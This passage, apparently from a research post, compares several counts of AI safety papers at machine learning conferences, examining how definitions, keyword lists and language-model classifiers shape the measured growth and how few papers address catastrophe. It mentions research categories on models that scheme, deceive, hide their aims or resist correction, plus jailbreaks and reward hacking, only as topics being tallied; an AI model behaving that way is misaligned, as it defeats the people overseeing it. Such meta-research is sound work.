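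The two lists had 4,317 papers in common. Silva and Oduro labeled 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They labeled most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning, in nearly equal numbers. They attribute this mismatch to Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety, which includes robustness, and to papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense. That is plausible, but the comparison would look much the same if DeepSeek were missing safety papers. It therefore supports the ethics labels but does little to test the safety labels.

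Kappa can also be misreported. Roytburg and Miller give a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 for two people who checked 120 of the filter's decisions. But 0.925 is exactly 111/120, and they report 111 cases beside it. The figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, in which case the kappa must be lower.

### Two counts, one family of models

The two narrow counts are not fully independent, but their agreement rules out some mistakes. The teams used different prompts and different numbers of stages, and Silva and Oduro included seven venues that are not in the Tracker, so the trend can't be due to one badly worded prompt or an error in one spreadsheet.

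The two sets of papers overlap a great deal. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supplied 40,885 of Silva and Oduro's 69,290 papers, and in four of the six years their total for these conferences is within one paper of the Tracker's. This overlap is a problem because both teams used DeepSeek models to read the papers, and related models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so a check by Gemma isn't fully independent either.

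*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the models count as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar accuracy.

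With the same correlation, two models are worth about 1.4 independent votes (2/1.39). This is only a rough guide because sorting papers is a different task. But two DeepSeek models probably share more errors than two models from Kohli's mixed panel, so the second count probably adds less than half a vote to the first.

The two sources' definitions are even more alike than their models. The Tracker's safety class is called "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", and Silva and Oduro's is "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment". The other three classes also match almost exactly, and all 17 of the Tracker's safety subtopics are among Silva and Oduro's 19. Any quirk in this scheme will show up in both series, however well the models apply it.

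Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on adversarial attacks counts as reliability if the target is a narrow image classifier and as safety if the target is a large language model. When researchers switched from image classifiers to language models, their papers therefore began to count as safety, even if they kept studying the same kind of attack for the same reasons. The Tracker's boundary between frontier safety and reliability could have a similar effect. Counting attacks on both kinds of model as safety would raise the starting share and give a smaller growth multiple.

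## Why do other counts show little or no growth in share?

Two other counts define safety much more broadly, and neither reports a steep rise in its share. Stanford's AI Index finds that papers on "responsible AI" have stayed near 8% of the programme at general AI conferences since 2019. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. These results differ from those of narrower counts mainly because a broad definition already included many papers in 2019, so hundreds of new ones increase the total by a much smaller factor. But the AI Index also seems to miss many recent safety papers, and ETO's 2% figure doesn't show whether the share has changed over time.

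### Four times as many papers, nearly the same share

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses keyword searches to count responsible AI papers at six conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and two meetings on AI ethics, AIES and FAccT. It sorts the papers into four groups: privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The number of responsible AI papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. Those on security and safety rose from 162 to 641 and are now the largest group. A paper can belong to more than one group, and the sum of the four groups exceeded the number of papers by 18 in 2019 and by 235 in 2025.

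Stanford HAI defines security as protection against cyber threats and misuse, and safety as working out what happens outside a system's normal conditions and managing the risks to people, the environment or political systems. It places robustness in the same layer of its framework, using the example of a food chain that forecasts demand with several models, which are triggered by bad weather, concerts and sporting events. A definition this wide covers both loss of control and ordinary stock shortages.

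The number of security and safety papers rose nearly fourfold, from 162 to 641. Over the same years, the total number of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR grew 4.5-fold, from 2,701 to 12,249, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), the post that introduced the AI Safety Research Tracker. If all six conferences had grown at that rate, the share of security and safety papers would have fallen slightly.

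Silva and Oduro list the number of papers at each of the six conferences from 2020 onward, which allows a closer comparison for those years. The table shows Stanford's counts divided by those totals, next to the Tracker's share.

| Year | Security and safety papers (AI Index) | All papers, six conferences | Share | Narrow safety share (Tracker, three conferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 168 | 5,417 | 3.1% | 0.7% |
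| 2021 | 215 | 6,253 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 285 | 6,646 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 276 | 8,580 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 521 | 11,738 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 641 | 15,945 | 4.0% | 6.1% |

Stanford may have used slightly different totals from Silva and Oduro's, but the difference must be small. Multiplying Stanford's published 2025 percentage for each conference by Silva and Oduro's totals gives 1,482 responsible AI papers, within 3% of the 1,521 Stanford reports.

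On these figures, the share of security and safety papers rose by about 30% in five years, with a dip in the middle. That is far less than the Tracker's 8.6-fold rise over the same period.

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. The Tracker's yearly count rose by 735 papers between 2019 and 2025. The same increase from Stanford's starting count of 162 would have been only a 5.5-fold rise, and because the conferences also grew, the share would have risen by about a fifth. The share in a broad count can therefore stay almost flat while hundreds of papers on misalignment and misuse are added, as long as older kinds of safety work stop growing.

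### The broad count is smaller than the narrow one

The starting point can't explain everything, because the AI Index found fewer papers than the Tracker in 2025. It found 641 on security and safety at six conferences, while the Tracker found 744 on safety at three of those six. If the AI Index's broader category included every paper the Tracker counted, its total would be at least 744.

Some of the missing papers are probably in another group. The Tracker counts research on how models work internally as safety, but in the AI Index it would naturally fall under transparency and explainability, which had 405 papers in 2025.

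However, the total for all four groups also looks too low. Responsible AI made up just under 8% of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025. The Tracker's narrow safety class alone made up 6.1%, which would leave less than 2% for papers on fairness, privacy and explanation. Silva and Oduro put ethics, most of it about fairness or privacy, at 4.2% of papers across seven machine learning and language conferences. The venues differ a little, but a keyword search that picked up both kinds of paper would probably have found about 10%.

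Stanford's security and safety count and the Tracker's rose by similar amounts in 2024, 245 and 269 papers, but in 2025 Stanford's rose by 120 and the Tracker's by 374. AAAI accounts for part of the gap, since responsible AI fell there from around 13% of papers to 8% in one year. The rest may be because new safety papers use words missing from Stanford's keyword list, or because the Tracker's language model applies the safety label too freely. Either way, the flat 8% share isn't strong evidence that the narrow kind of safety research failed to grow.

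### Two per cent of what?

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles across the whole AI literature between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

ETO counts articles in a database of more than 280 million scholarly works, including journal articles and preprints. If its 45,000 safety articles are 2% of AI research, the total is about 2.25 million. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023, or about 1% of that total. Even if half of those papers were about safety, ETO's percentage would rise by at most about half a percentage point.

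ETO's figures are compatible with a rising share, because the post describes safety as "still only 2%" of AI research but gives no share for 2018. If AI research as a whole doubled between 2018 and 2023, safety's share also roughly doubled, from about 1% to 2%. The share stayed flat only if all AI research quadrupled, as safety research did. The 312% growth in safety research is also faster than the growth the AI Index shows for security and safety over a similar period (from 162 papers in 2019 to 276 in 2023).

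ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract. It displays these figures in its Research Almanac and, in the tool's *Documentation*, asks readers to treat them as estimates because research topics have fuzzy boundaries.

### What ETO includes and leaves out

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs, with minimal harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world. The idea behind it is that a system may meet data, demands or attacks in use that it never met in development. Its list of included topics is long:

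- robustness, including adversarial examples and inputs unlike the training data
- explaining what AI systems do
- specifying goals properly, and alignment with human values
- unwanted bias, and ways to build a particular definition of fairness into a system
- monitoring, control, testing and verification
- training for users and developers
- AI systems that cooperate with people.

ETO ordinarily leaves out moral arguments about what fairness should mean, most research on protecting privacy, and the use of AI for safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention. General improvements in accuracy don't count either. Papers on public policy are less likely to qualify, even if they discuss AI safety.

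Some of these exclusions particularly affect writing about catastrophe. ETO doesn't normally count research agendas, so it might well exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligence into five technical problems. ETO also requires harm to follow directly from the actions of a deployed system. It gives the example of an article about how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise governments, which would not count.

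ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and reasonably warns people who care mainly about longer-term dangers that its figures may cover different research from what they have in mind. The definition includes many topics but is strict about how directly an AI system must cause the harm.

### From 83 rules to 45,000 articles

To apply the definition at scale, ETO trained a classifier, a program that decides whether each article is about safety. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database, staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 possible safety articles and labelled each one. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time, and no program can be much more reliable than people working from the same definition.

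The team then wrote 83 simple rules for guessing the label. Of the rules, 69 were based on particular words, text patterns or dates, and 14 on whether an article belonged to a cluster with similar wording. ETO kept only rules that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they picked out. It used them to give rough labels to a larger set of articles, then trained the final classifier on those labels.

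On hand-labelled articles set aside for testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier marked as safety were correctly marked (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the real safety articles (its recall). If both rates held across the whole literature, the errors would nearly cancel, and the true number of safety articles would be 45,000 × 0.731/0.798, or about 41,000.

The classifier's published scores probably don't hold for the literature as a whole. ETO gathered its test articles partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, and the scores imply that about three in ten of them were about safety. In the whole literature the share is closer to one in fifty, so false positives make up a larger part of the articles the classifier flags. Suppose that 1% of AI articles are about safety, and that the classifier finds 80% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about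 1.8% of the literature, close to ETO's actual 2%, and more than half of the flagged articles would not be about safety.

The rules based on dates are a bigger problem for measuring growth. ETO used publication year as a clue because it thought this would help separate safety articles from the rest. That makes sense for classifying articles, but it is circular when the labels are then used to measure a trend. If a recent date made an article more likely to be labeled as safety, the labeling itself produced some of the 312% growth. How much depends on the weight given to those rules.

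### Keywords or a model that reads

The advantage of a keyword search is that anyone can repeat it and get the same answer. Its main weakness, which also appeared in the workshop titles, is that words have several meanings. Silva and Oduro rejected keywords for this reason.

Roytburg and Miller's list shows how difficult it is to choose the words. Their 114 safety keywords include specific terms such as "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) and "power-seeking", but also "testing", "validation" and "phase transitions". The list caught 91% of the known safety papers in their test, but it also produced many false hits, so they added a language model as a second filter.

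Roytburg and Miller report that the filter removed 47% of the papers with a matching keyword at NeurIPS but only 2% at ICLR. The two conferences publish similar work, so there is no obvious reason why the same keywords would be so much more reliable at ICLR. The search or the filter probably worked differently for the two sets of papers, which is a reason not to use this data to compare conferences.

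Keywords also go out of date, which can distort a trend in either direction. A list drawn up in 2019 would miss papers on "jailbreaks", the prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, and make growth look too slow. Roytburg and Miller took their words from recent surveys of the field, so their list is more likely to miss older papers and make growth look too fast.

A language model can use the rest of the abstract to interpret a word, so changes in vocabulary affect its classifications less. But the prompt still has to define safety, and small differences in that definition can change how hundreds of papers are classified.

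### The same 1,882 papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro show the effect in a comparison with Roytburg and Miller's list. They used their first-stage screen to sort the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety into four classes.

| Class in Silva and Oduro's screen | Share of the 1,882 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 |
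| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Nearly three-quarters of one team's safety papers are therefore something else to the other team, even at the more generous of its two stages.

The 583 reliability papers are the easiest to explain, because Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly. Silva and Oduro kept reliability separate so that ordinary improvements in it would not count as safety. They suggest that anyone who prefers a broad definition can combine the two classes, which would raise the match from 27% to 58%.

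The 604 papers in general machine learning are harder to account for. Silva and Oduro give conservative reinforcement learning as an example of safety words used in another sense. In this method, an agent that learns from recorded data avoids actions that the data doesn't cover well. Researchers often want this only because it improves the agent's score. But avoiding unfamiliar actions is also a sensible precaution wherever a rare mistake would do great harm, so some of these papers may matter for tail risk even if their authors never thought about it.

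The two lists agreed on 96.6% of papers at FAccT but only 37.3% at NeurIPS. The choice of definition therefore matters most at conferences like NeurIPS, whose growth people cite.

### When the target changed from images to language

Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety, but not attacks on image classifiers. This rule could produce a large growth multiple by itself. Suppose 4% of papers every year are about attacks and defences, and the share of those papers that are about language models rises from 5% in 2020 to 80% in 2025. A count of only the language-model papers would rise from 0.2% of all papers to 3.2%, a 16-fold increase, while a count that included both kinds of target would stay at 4%. These numbers are invented, but the switch to language models was real. At least one other rule works in the same direction, since it counts extracting private training data from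 a large language model as safety, but methods for protecting privacy during training as ethics.

The Tracker's own figures show that a change of target in attack research can explain at most about half of the rise in share, measured in percentage points. The share of safety papers rose from 0.6% in 2019–2021 to 7.2% in 2025 and 2026 combined (1,743 of 24,228 papers). Across all years, the Tracker lists 783 papers on adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, the areas closest to the older work on attacks. Even if all 783 had appeared in 2025 and 2026, removing them would leave 960 safety papers, or 4.0%.

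Research on explaining models may also have started to count as safety work when it shifted from image classifiers to the insides of language models. Removing all 657 interpretability papers in the same way leaves a share of 1.3%, still twice the early share. This removes far too many papers, since some are older and many address problems that nobody studied in 2019. The remaining growth shows that definitions could account for much of the increase, but not all of it.

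*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes the Tracker as using the same four classes but mentions no exception for vision models. The results suggest that the Tracker follows a similar rule, applied less strictly. It lists only 105 safety papers for 2020–2022, while the AI Index found 668 on security and safety at its six conferences, so most papers on attacking image classifiers must have gone into another class. But adversarial robustness was still the Tracker's largest safety area in those years, whereas more than half of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data for 2020 were about understanding models.

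The Tracker probably included more of the older robustness papers, which would raise its early share and lower its growth multiple. That could explain why its rise from 2020 to 2025 was 8.6-fold while Silva and Oduro's was 13-fold, though the difference could also be due to chance.

The type of model attacked is a poor guide to the size of the harm. An attack that hides a stop sign from a self-driving car can kill people, which is far worse than making a small chatbot swear. There is still a reasonable case for treating attacks on language models differently from attacks on image classifiers, because somebody who breaks the safeguards of a capable language model may get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, which no image classifier can provide.

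### Which definition suits tail risk?

The broad definition fits rare inputs and rare, serious errors better. It includes robustness and research on whether a system can tell that its inputs no longer resemble its training data. Power grids and hospitals need both, whatever kind of model they use. People who worried about superintelligence also considered this part of their subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists robustness to changed inputs among its five problems, along with "reward hacking", in which a system exploits flaws in the measure of its success. A broad count is also more practical because its boundary doesn't shift when researchers move from one type of model to another.

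The narrow definition is useful because it covers catastrophes without precedent, such as loss of control, which a broad count mixes with everyday failures. If papers on loss of control went from 0.1% of a programme to 0.5%, a broad category at 4% would rise to 4.4%. That is a smaller change than the one between 2022 and 2023, which had no obvious cause. A count meant to show whether researchers have become more interested in such catastrophes has to separate papers about them from papers on demand forecasts and credit scores.

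Neither definition sorts papers by how rare or how harmful a failure would be. Under the narrow definition, training a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully can count as safety, while a proof that an insulin pump will almost never give a fatal dose counts as reliability. The broad definition includes both, along with much work on errors that are neither rare nor serious.

The narrow count is the better starting point for judging whether machine learning researchers now take catastrophic failure seriously, but it needs to be read alongside the reliability count. Silva and Oduro labelled papers in both classes for every year from 2020 to 2025, so their data could show what the new safety papers replaced. If reliability's share fell by as much as safety's rose, researchers may mostly have carried on with similar problems in newer models. If reliability's share held steady, the extra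 safety papers replaced work that had little to do with safety of any kind.

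## How many of the papers deal with catastrophic failure?

Few of the papers in either narrow count of safety research are directly about catastrophe. The four subtopics closest to it are AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk. Together they make up 1.3% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers and 4.3% of the Tracker's. Most of the other papers try to explain how models work, train them to behave better or find ways to attack them. Fear of catastrophe may well motivate some of that research, and a generous reading puts the share above 40%, but readers can seldom tell from a title and abstract why someone did the work.

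### What the counted papers study

Both projects assigned each safety paper one main subtopic. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, comes first in both. Alignment training means training a model to follow human intentions or values, and scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check.

| Main subtopic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
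|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
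| AI control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| All others | 166 (7.1%) | 209 (9.6%) |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the papers Silva and Oduro classified as safety. They count interpretability as safety whenever it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model is a toy built for the experiment. Interpretability, the largest subtopic, therefore includes papers only distantly related to accidents.

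Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25.1% of the Tracker's papers and 25.2% of Silva and Oduro's. The two subtopics are almost equal in the Tracker, but Silva and Oduro count more than three times as many red-teaming papers as robustness papers. Both subtopics involve attacking a model, so a paper could easily go under either. Counts for the larger groupings look fairly reliable, unlike counts for the subtopics within them.

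### 28 papers or 101

The Tracker has 101 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk, about one in every 550 that the conferences accepted. Silva and Oduro have 28, or one in 2,500. Control research looks for safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to defeat them. Papers on scheming and deception study models that hide their aims from the people in charge. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with, for example, a major cyberattack, and biorisk research deals with AI's possible role in creating biological weapons.

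The choice of venues explains little of this gap. Silva and Oduro's three ethics conferences published only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, so leaving them out could not raise the share above 1.3%. The language conferences might explain more of it if they attract work on toxic output but little on scheming.

The Tracker also covers 2026, which accounts for 43% of its safety papers, but the extra year probably explains only part of the difference. If the four subtopics made up 1.3% of the Tracker's safety papers up to 2025, as they did in the other count, that would be 17 papers. The other 84 would have to be from 2026 and would make up 8.4% of that year's safety papers. A jump that large in one year is possible but unlikely.

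Labelling probably explains much of the rest. Silva and Oduro used two labels that the Tracker lacks, one for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and one for auditing and third-party evaluation (13). A test of a model's harmful behaviour given one of these labels could have counted as a dangerous-capability evaluation in the Tracker. Moving 67 of the 104 papers to that category would raise Silva and Oduro's share to 4.3%. But the extra labels can't easily explain why the Tracker also has more papers on scheming and control (43, compared with 16).

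Neither total is precise. Silva and Oduro's table counts each paper only under its main subtopic, so a paper on detecting deception from a model's internals may count under interpretability and not under deception. When a second language model sorted a sample of the papers into broader groups of subtopics, its labels matched the first model's for 85% of them. If 2% of the 1,581 papers in the three largest subtopics belonged with the 28, that count would more than double.

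Catastrophic misuse also appears to be a minority subject when papers are sorted by type of harm. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language conferences for safety keywords. False or misleading information and discrimination were the leading subjects from 2022 to 2025. Malicious use came third, with far fewer papers, even though the category combined child abuse material and cyberattacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The matches were not checked by hand because there were too many papers. The search also had no category for loss of control, so it does not show how many papers deal with that subject.

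### Do the papers measure rare failures?

A paper on an ordinary subject could still contribute to the study of tail risk by estimating how often a rare failure occurs. Neither project labels papers that do this, but Silva and Oduro recorded the kinds of evidence each abstract mentions. Of the safety papers, 93.8% rely on automated metrics, meaning results that a computer can score. About 38% analyse a model's internals and 21.4% design attacks. Only 0.8%, fewer than 20 papers, draw on deployed systems, and 0.4% audit one.

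The 93.8% figure doesn't by itself show that researchers neglect very rare failures. A study of such failures would probably use automated metrics too, since a computer can score a billion outputs as well as a thousand. The scarcity of evidence from deployment is a stronger sign of neglect, because the logs of a popular product might contain failures too rare for a benchmark to catch.

Few outsiders have such logs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. It notes that only the companies can see how their products respond to different users, which incidents have occurred and what their internal tests found. Companies also have reason to keep this material private, since a detailed record of failures could help someone sue them.

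Outsiders mostly use benchmarks instead, which Strauss and colleagues argue are backward-looking. Researchers build them around known failures of older models and must label every item in advance, so the tests cover only what people already know how to measure. This seriously limits their use for studying catastrophes without precedent.

The attack papers come closest to studying tail risk, because they deliberately look for bad outcomes. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, which may be enough for a security engineer, who can expect real attackers to look for failures too. But an insurer can't learn from it how often the failure will happen by accident.

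Silva and Oduro found no mention of harm in the abstracts of 37% of the safety papers, or roughly 800 papers. Only 11.3% of the abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, but this figure excludes abstracts that mention catastrophic risk in general terms, so it can't be used to measure interest in catastrophe.

### What two conference papers leave out

Adversarial examples dominated the robustness research that Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, mapped through citations. One of the two most cited papers was *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015), which appeared at ICLR. An earlier paper had shown that tiny changes to a photo of a school bus could make a model confidently call it an ostrich. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation and a quick way to make such images:

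altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image and J is the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases it. One network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way.

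Such images would almost never arise by chance, so the paper does concern rare inputs. But the 89.4% is a failure rate under attack, and the paper doesn't estimate how often anyone would attack a real system or how much harm a mistake would do. That harm could range from none, if the system misreads a digit, to a death, if it misreads a stop sign.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a dangerous-capability paper from ICML, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge that could help someone prepare an attack, but leave out the most dangerous details. The researchers also tried to remove this knowledge from models, which brought scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions close to chance.

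The harm these papers address is severe, but a benchmark score doesn't give the probability of a disaster. Suppose N people a year attempt an attack, a model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, and a successful attack causes a loss L. The model then adds N × (p₁ − p₀) × L to the expected annual loss. The benchmark gives indirect evidence about p₁ − p₀ and none about N or L. Even p₁ − p₀ remains uncertain, because passing an exam on viruses is much easier than growing a virus.

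This paper would also be hard to label. It could count as a dangerous-capability evaluation because of its questions, or as alignment training because of its method for removing knowledge. Alignment training is not one of the four catastrophic subtopics.

### Could 1.3% be far too low?

Someone who worries about scheming models may decide the best response is to learn how models work. The resulting paper might describe how a small network does arithmetic without mentioning deception, and it would fall under interpretability in both counts. Similar worries could motivate oversight research, since people will need to supervise systems that know more than they do. Restricting the total to four subtopics leaves out all of this work.

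The table shows how much the answer depends on which subtopics are included. Its second row adds scalable oversight, monitoring, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), strategy and forecasting, and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to have a fault they want to study).

| Subtopics included | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| The four catastrophic subtopics | 101 (4.3%) | 28 (1.3%) |
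| Plus oversight, monitoring, model organisms, agent foundations and strategy | 358 (15.4%) | 205 (9.4%) |
| Plus interpretability | 1,015 (43.6%) | 966 (44.3%) |
| Plus alignment training | 1,472 (63.2%) | 1,364 (62.5%) |

The second row seems the most reasonable measure of what the papers are about, because most of those subjects make little sense without some concern about systems that people can't easily check or control. Including all the interpretability papers is too generous, because people study the inside of models for many reasons, including curiosity and the hope of building better ones. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have encouraged work on explaining AI decisions, because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation.

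Critics of the field disagree about the same kinds of paper. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment and evaluation research to a philosophy focused on unlikely but catastrophic futures, and they think it has drawn companies away from present harms. Silva and Oduro leave alignment training out of their 28 papers and are surprised that so little research addresses catastrophe. Both could be right, since Strauss and colleagues describe the research's origins and Silva and Oduro describe its subject.

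Classifying papers by motive can leave out work by people who are worried about catastrophic risk. The compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI, asked whether a borderline paper would exist if nobody were motivated by that subject. By this test, the compiler thought some papers by Dan Hendrycks probably didn't belong on the list. Hendrycks later helped found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.

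### Research that bypasses the main track

Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The last exclusion probably matters a good deal for dangerous-capability evaluations, since many of them are benchmarks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had to look well beyond the proceedings for safety papers because the field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted entirely to it. Of their 1,780 safety papers, 1,397 came from a search of 35 research organisations and individual authors. Words about catastrophic risk helped to distinguish the safety papers from a similar number on AI ethics. The risks covered in the safety papers include AI-assisted coups and the design of biochemical weapons.

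The search included several organisations whose main purpose is to study catastrophe, so the collection can't show how common the subject is in safety research generally. Even so, the most common risk in the collection was a poorly specified system, a category that includes unsuitable modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely and unreliable benchmarks.

Research on safety cases also appears mostly outside conferences. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies, of which 40 were journal articles, 35 were preprints and 31 were conference papers.

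Company research is harder to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, but left out unpublished work and anything that companies had shared in another form. A company may want to keep a result from its competitors, or its staff may not want the trouble of writing a paper. In the online discussion of the study, one reader reported that an automated list behind it missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on the inner mechanisms of models. Another noted that the study found no papers on AI control. The near absence of control research from the proceedings may therefore partly reflect how little of it companies were publishing anywhere then.

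*I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a larger collection, which a former trader built using Anthropic's Claude models. The trader started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Claude confidently classed as safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, compared with 2,319 in the Tracker since 2020. The two collections use different definitions, and the citation method favours subjects close to the original 350. Blog posts are still underrepresented, so the full body of work must be larger.

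Because of the missing work, 28 papers is much too low an estimate of how much research on catastrophe exists. The missing work matters less to someone asking whether the main conferences have taken up the subject, because even an excellent report on a company's website isn't evidence of what NeurIPS reviewers accept or what most attendees work on.

### The case for counting ordinary failures

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) rejects the view that safety research ought to be about catastrophe, which underlies the objection that 1.3% is too low. It is an earlier review by the two researchers who wrote *Bridging the Gap*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383, with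 a cut-off date of November 1, 2023.

The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example models that misread corrupted images or learn from wrongly labelled data. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included theoretical work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and a few papers directly about existential risk. According to *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), about two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test a practical remedy.

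Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues an older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They regard existential risk as a legitimate subject, but think that equating AI safety with it may shut out researchers who approach safety differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general.

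The review's method made some of these results more likely. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, and the review ended just before the number of narrow safety papers rose sharply in 2024. It also excluded the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The order of the eight groups is therefore weak evidence about the field today, but the argument that ordinary failures are part of safety doesn't depend on that order.

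Kasirzadeh answers the objection that repairs to present systems won't work on a superintelligent one by pointing to early aircraft inspections, which were also simple but grew into strict rules through decades of learning from failures. This is persuasive for failures that people survive and can investigate, but a permanent loss of control might leave no second chance. Kasirzadeh's proposal for a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, would help more with that risk, because a near miss can reveal some of the steps towards a disaster that hasn't happened.

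Others defend talk of extinction because it attracts attention and funding. Kasirzadeh replies that it does harm when it crowds out other research or makes people distrust AI governance. But papers directly about catastrophe are too few at the main conferences to have displaced much other research there.

A share of 1.3% or 4.3% makes the total number of safety papers poor evidence of attention to catastrophe, since almost all of them could be there for other reasons. If ordinary failures are a proper part of safety, such a low share needn't mean that the field has strayed from its purpose.

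### Why nobody has scored the papers for catastrophic risk

A more direct approach would be to score every paper for its relevance to existential risk. The Tracker's makers wanted to include such a score but left it out because they found that language models judge such relevance poorly. They add that human judgements can also contradict each other.

Human disagreement is the harder problem. Developers can improve a model's labels by comparing them with correct answers, but here experts may not agree on the answers. One may think interpretability is the best hope of catching a deceptive model, while another thinks it will never work on large systems. They would score the same interpretability paper very differently even after reading all of it, so a language model's score could not match both.

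The percentages by subtopic therefore can't be converted into a number of papers that reduce the risk of catastrophe. Readers could agree more easily on the answers to narrower questions, such as whether a paper names a severe or irreversible harm, whether it estimates or bounds the frequency of a rare failure, and whether it tests its method against a model trying to defeat it. Several people could answer these questions for a random sample of full papers. If about 5% of papers had a given feature, a sample of 400 would measure that share to within roughly two percentage points.

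## Who writes the safety papers, and does the growth come from the mainstream?

About 85% of the growth in safety papers since 2019 comes from authors with no recorded tie to a safety organisation or funder. This is better evidence of mainstream interest than the total number of papers, because a small, well-funded community could produce a steep rise by itself. If donors who fear catastrophe paid for 500 more researchers, and each got one paper a year into NeurIPS, the annual count would rise by 500 even if nobody else in machine learning had changed their mind. Donor funding can't explain growth among people who don't receive it, although those people may write safety papers for reasons other than concern about catastrophe.

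### From a third of the papers to a sixth

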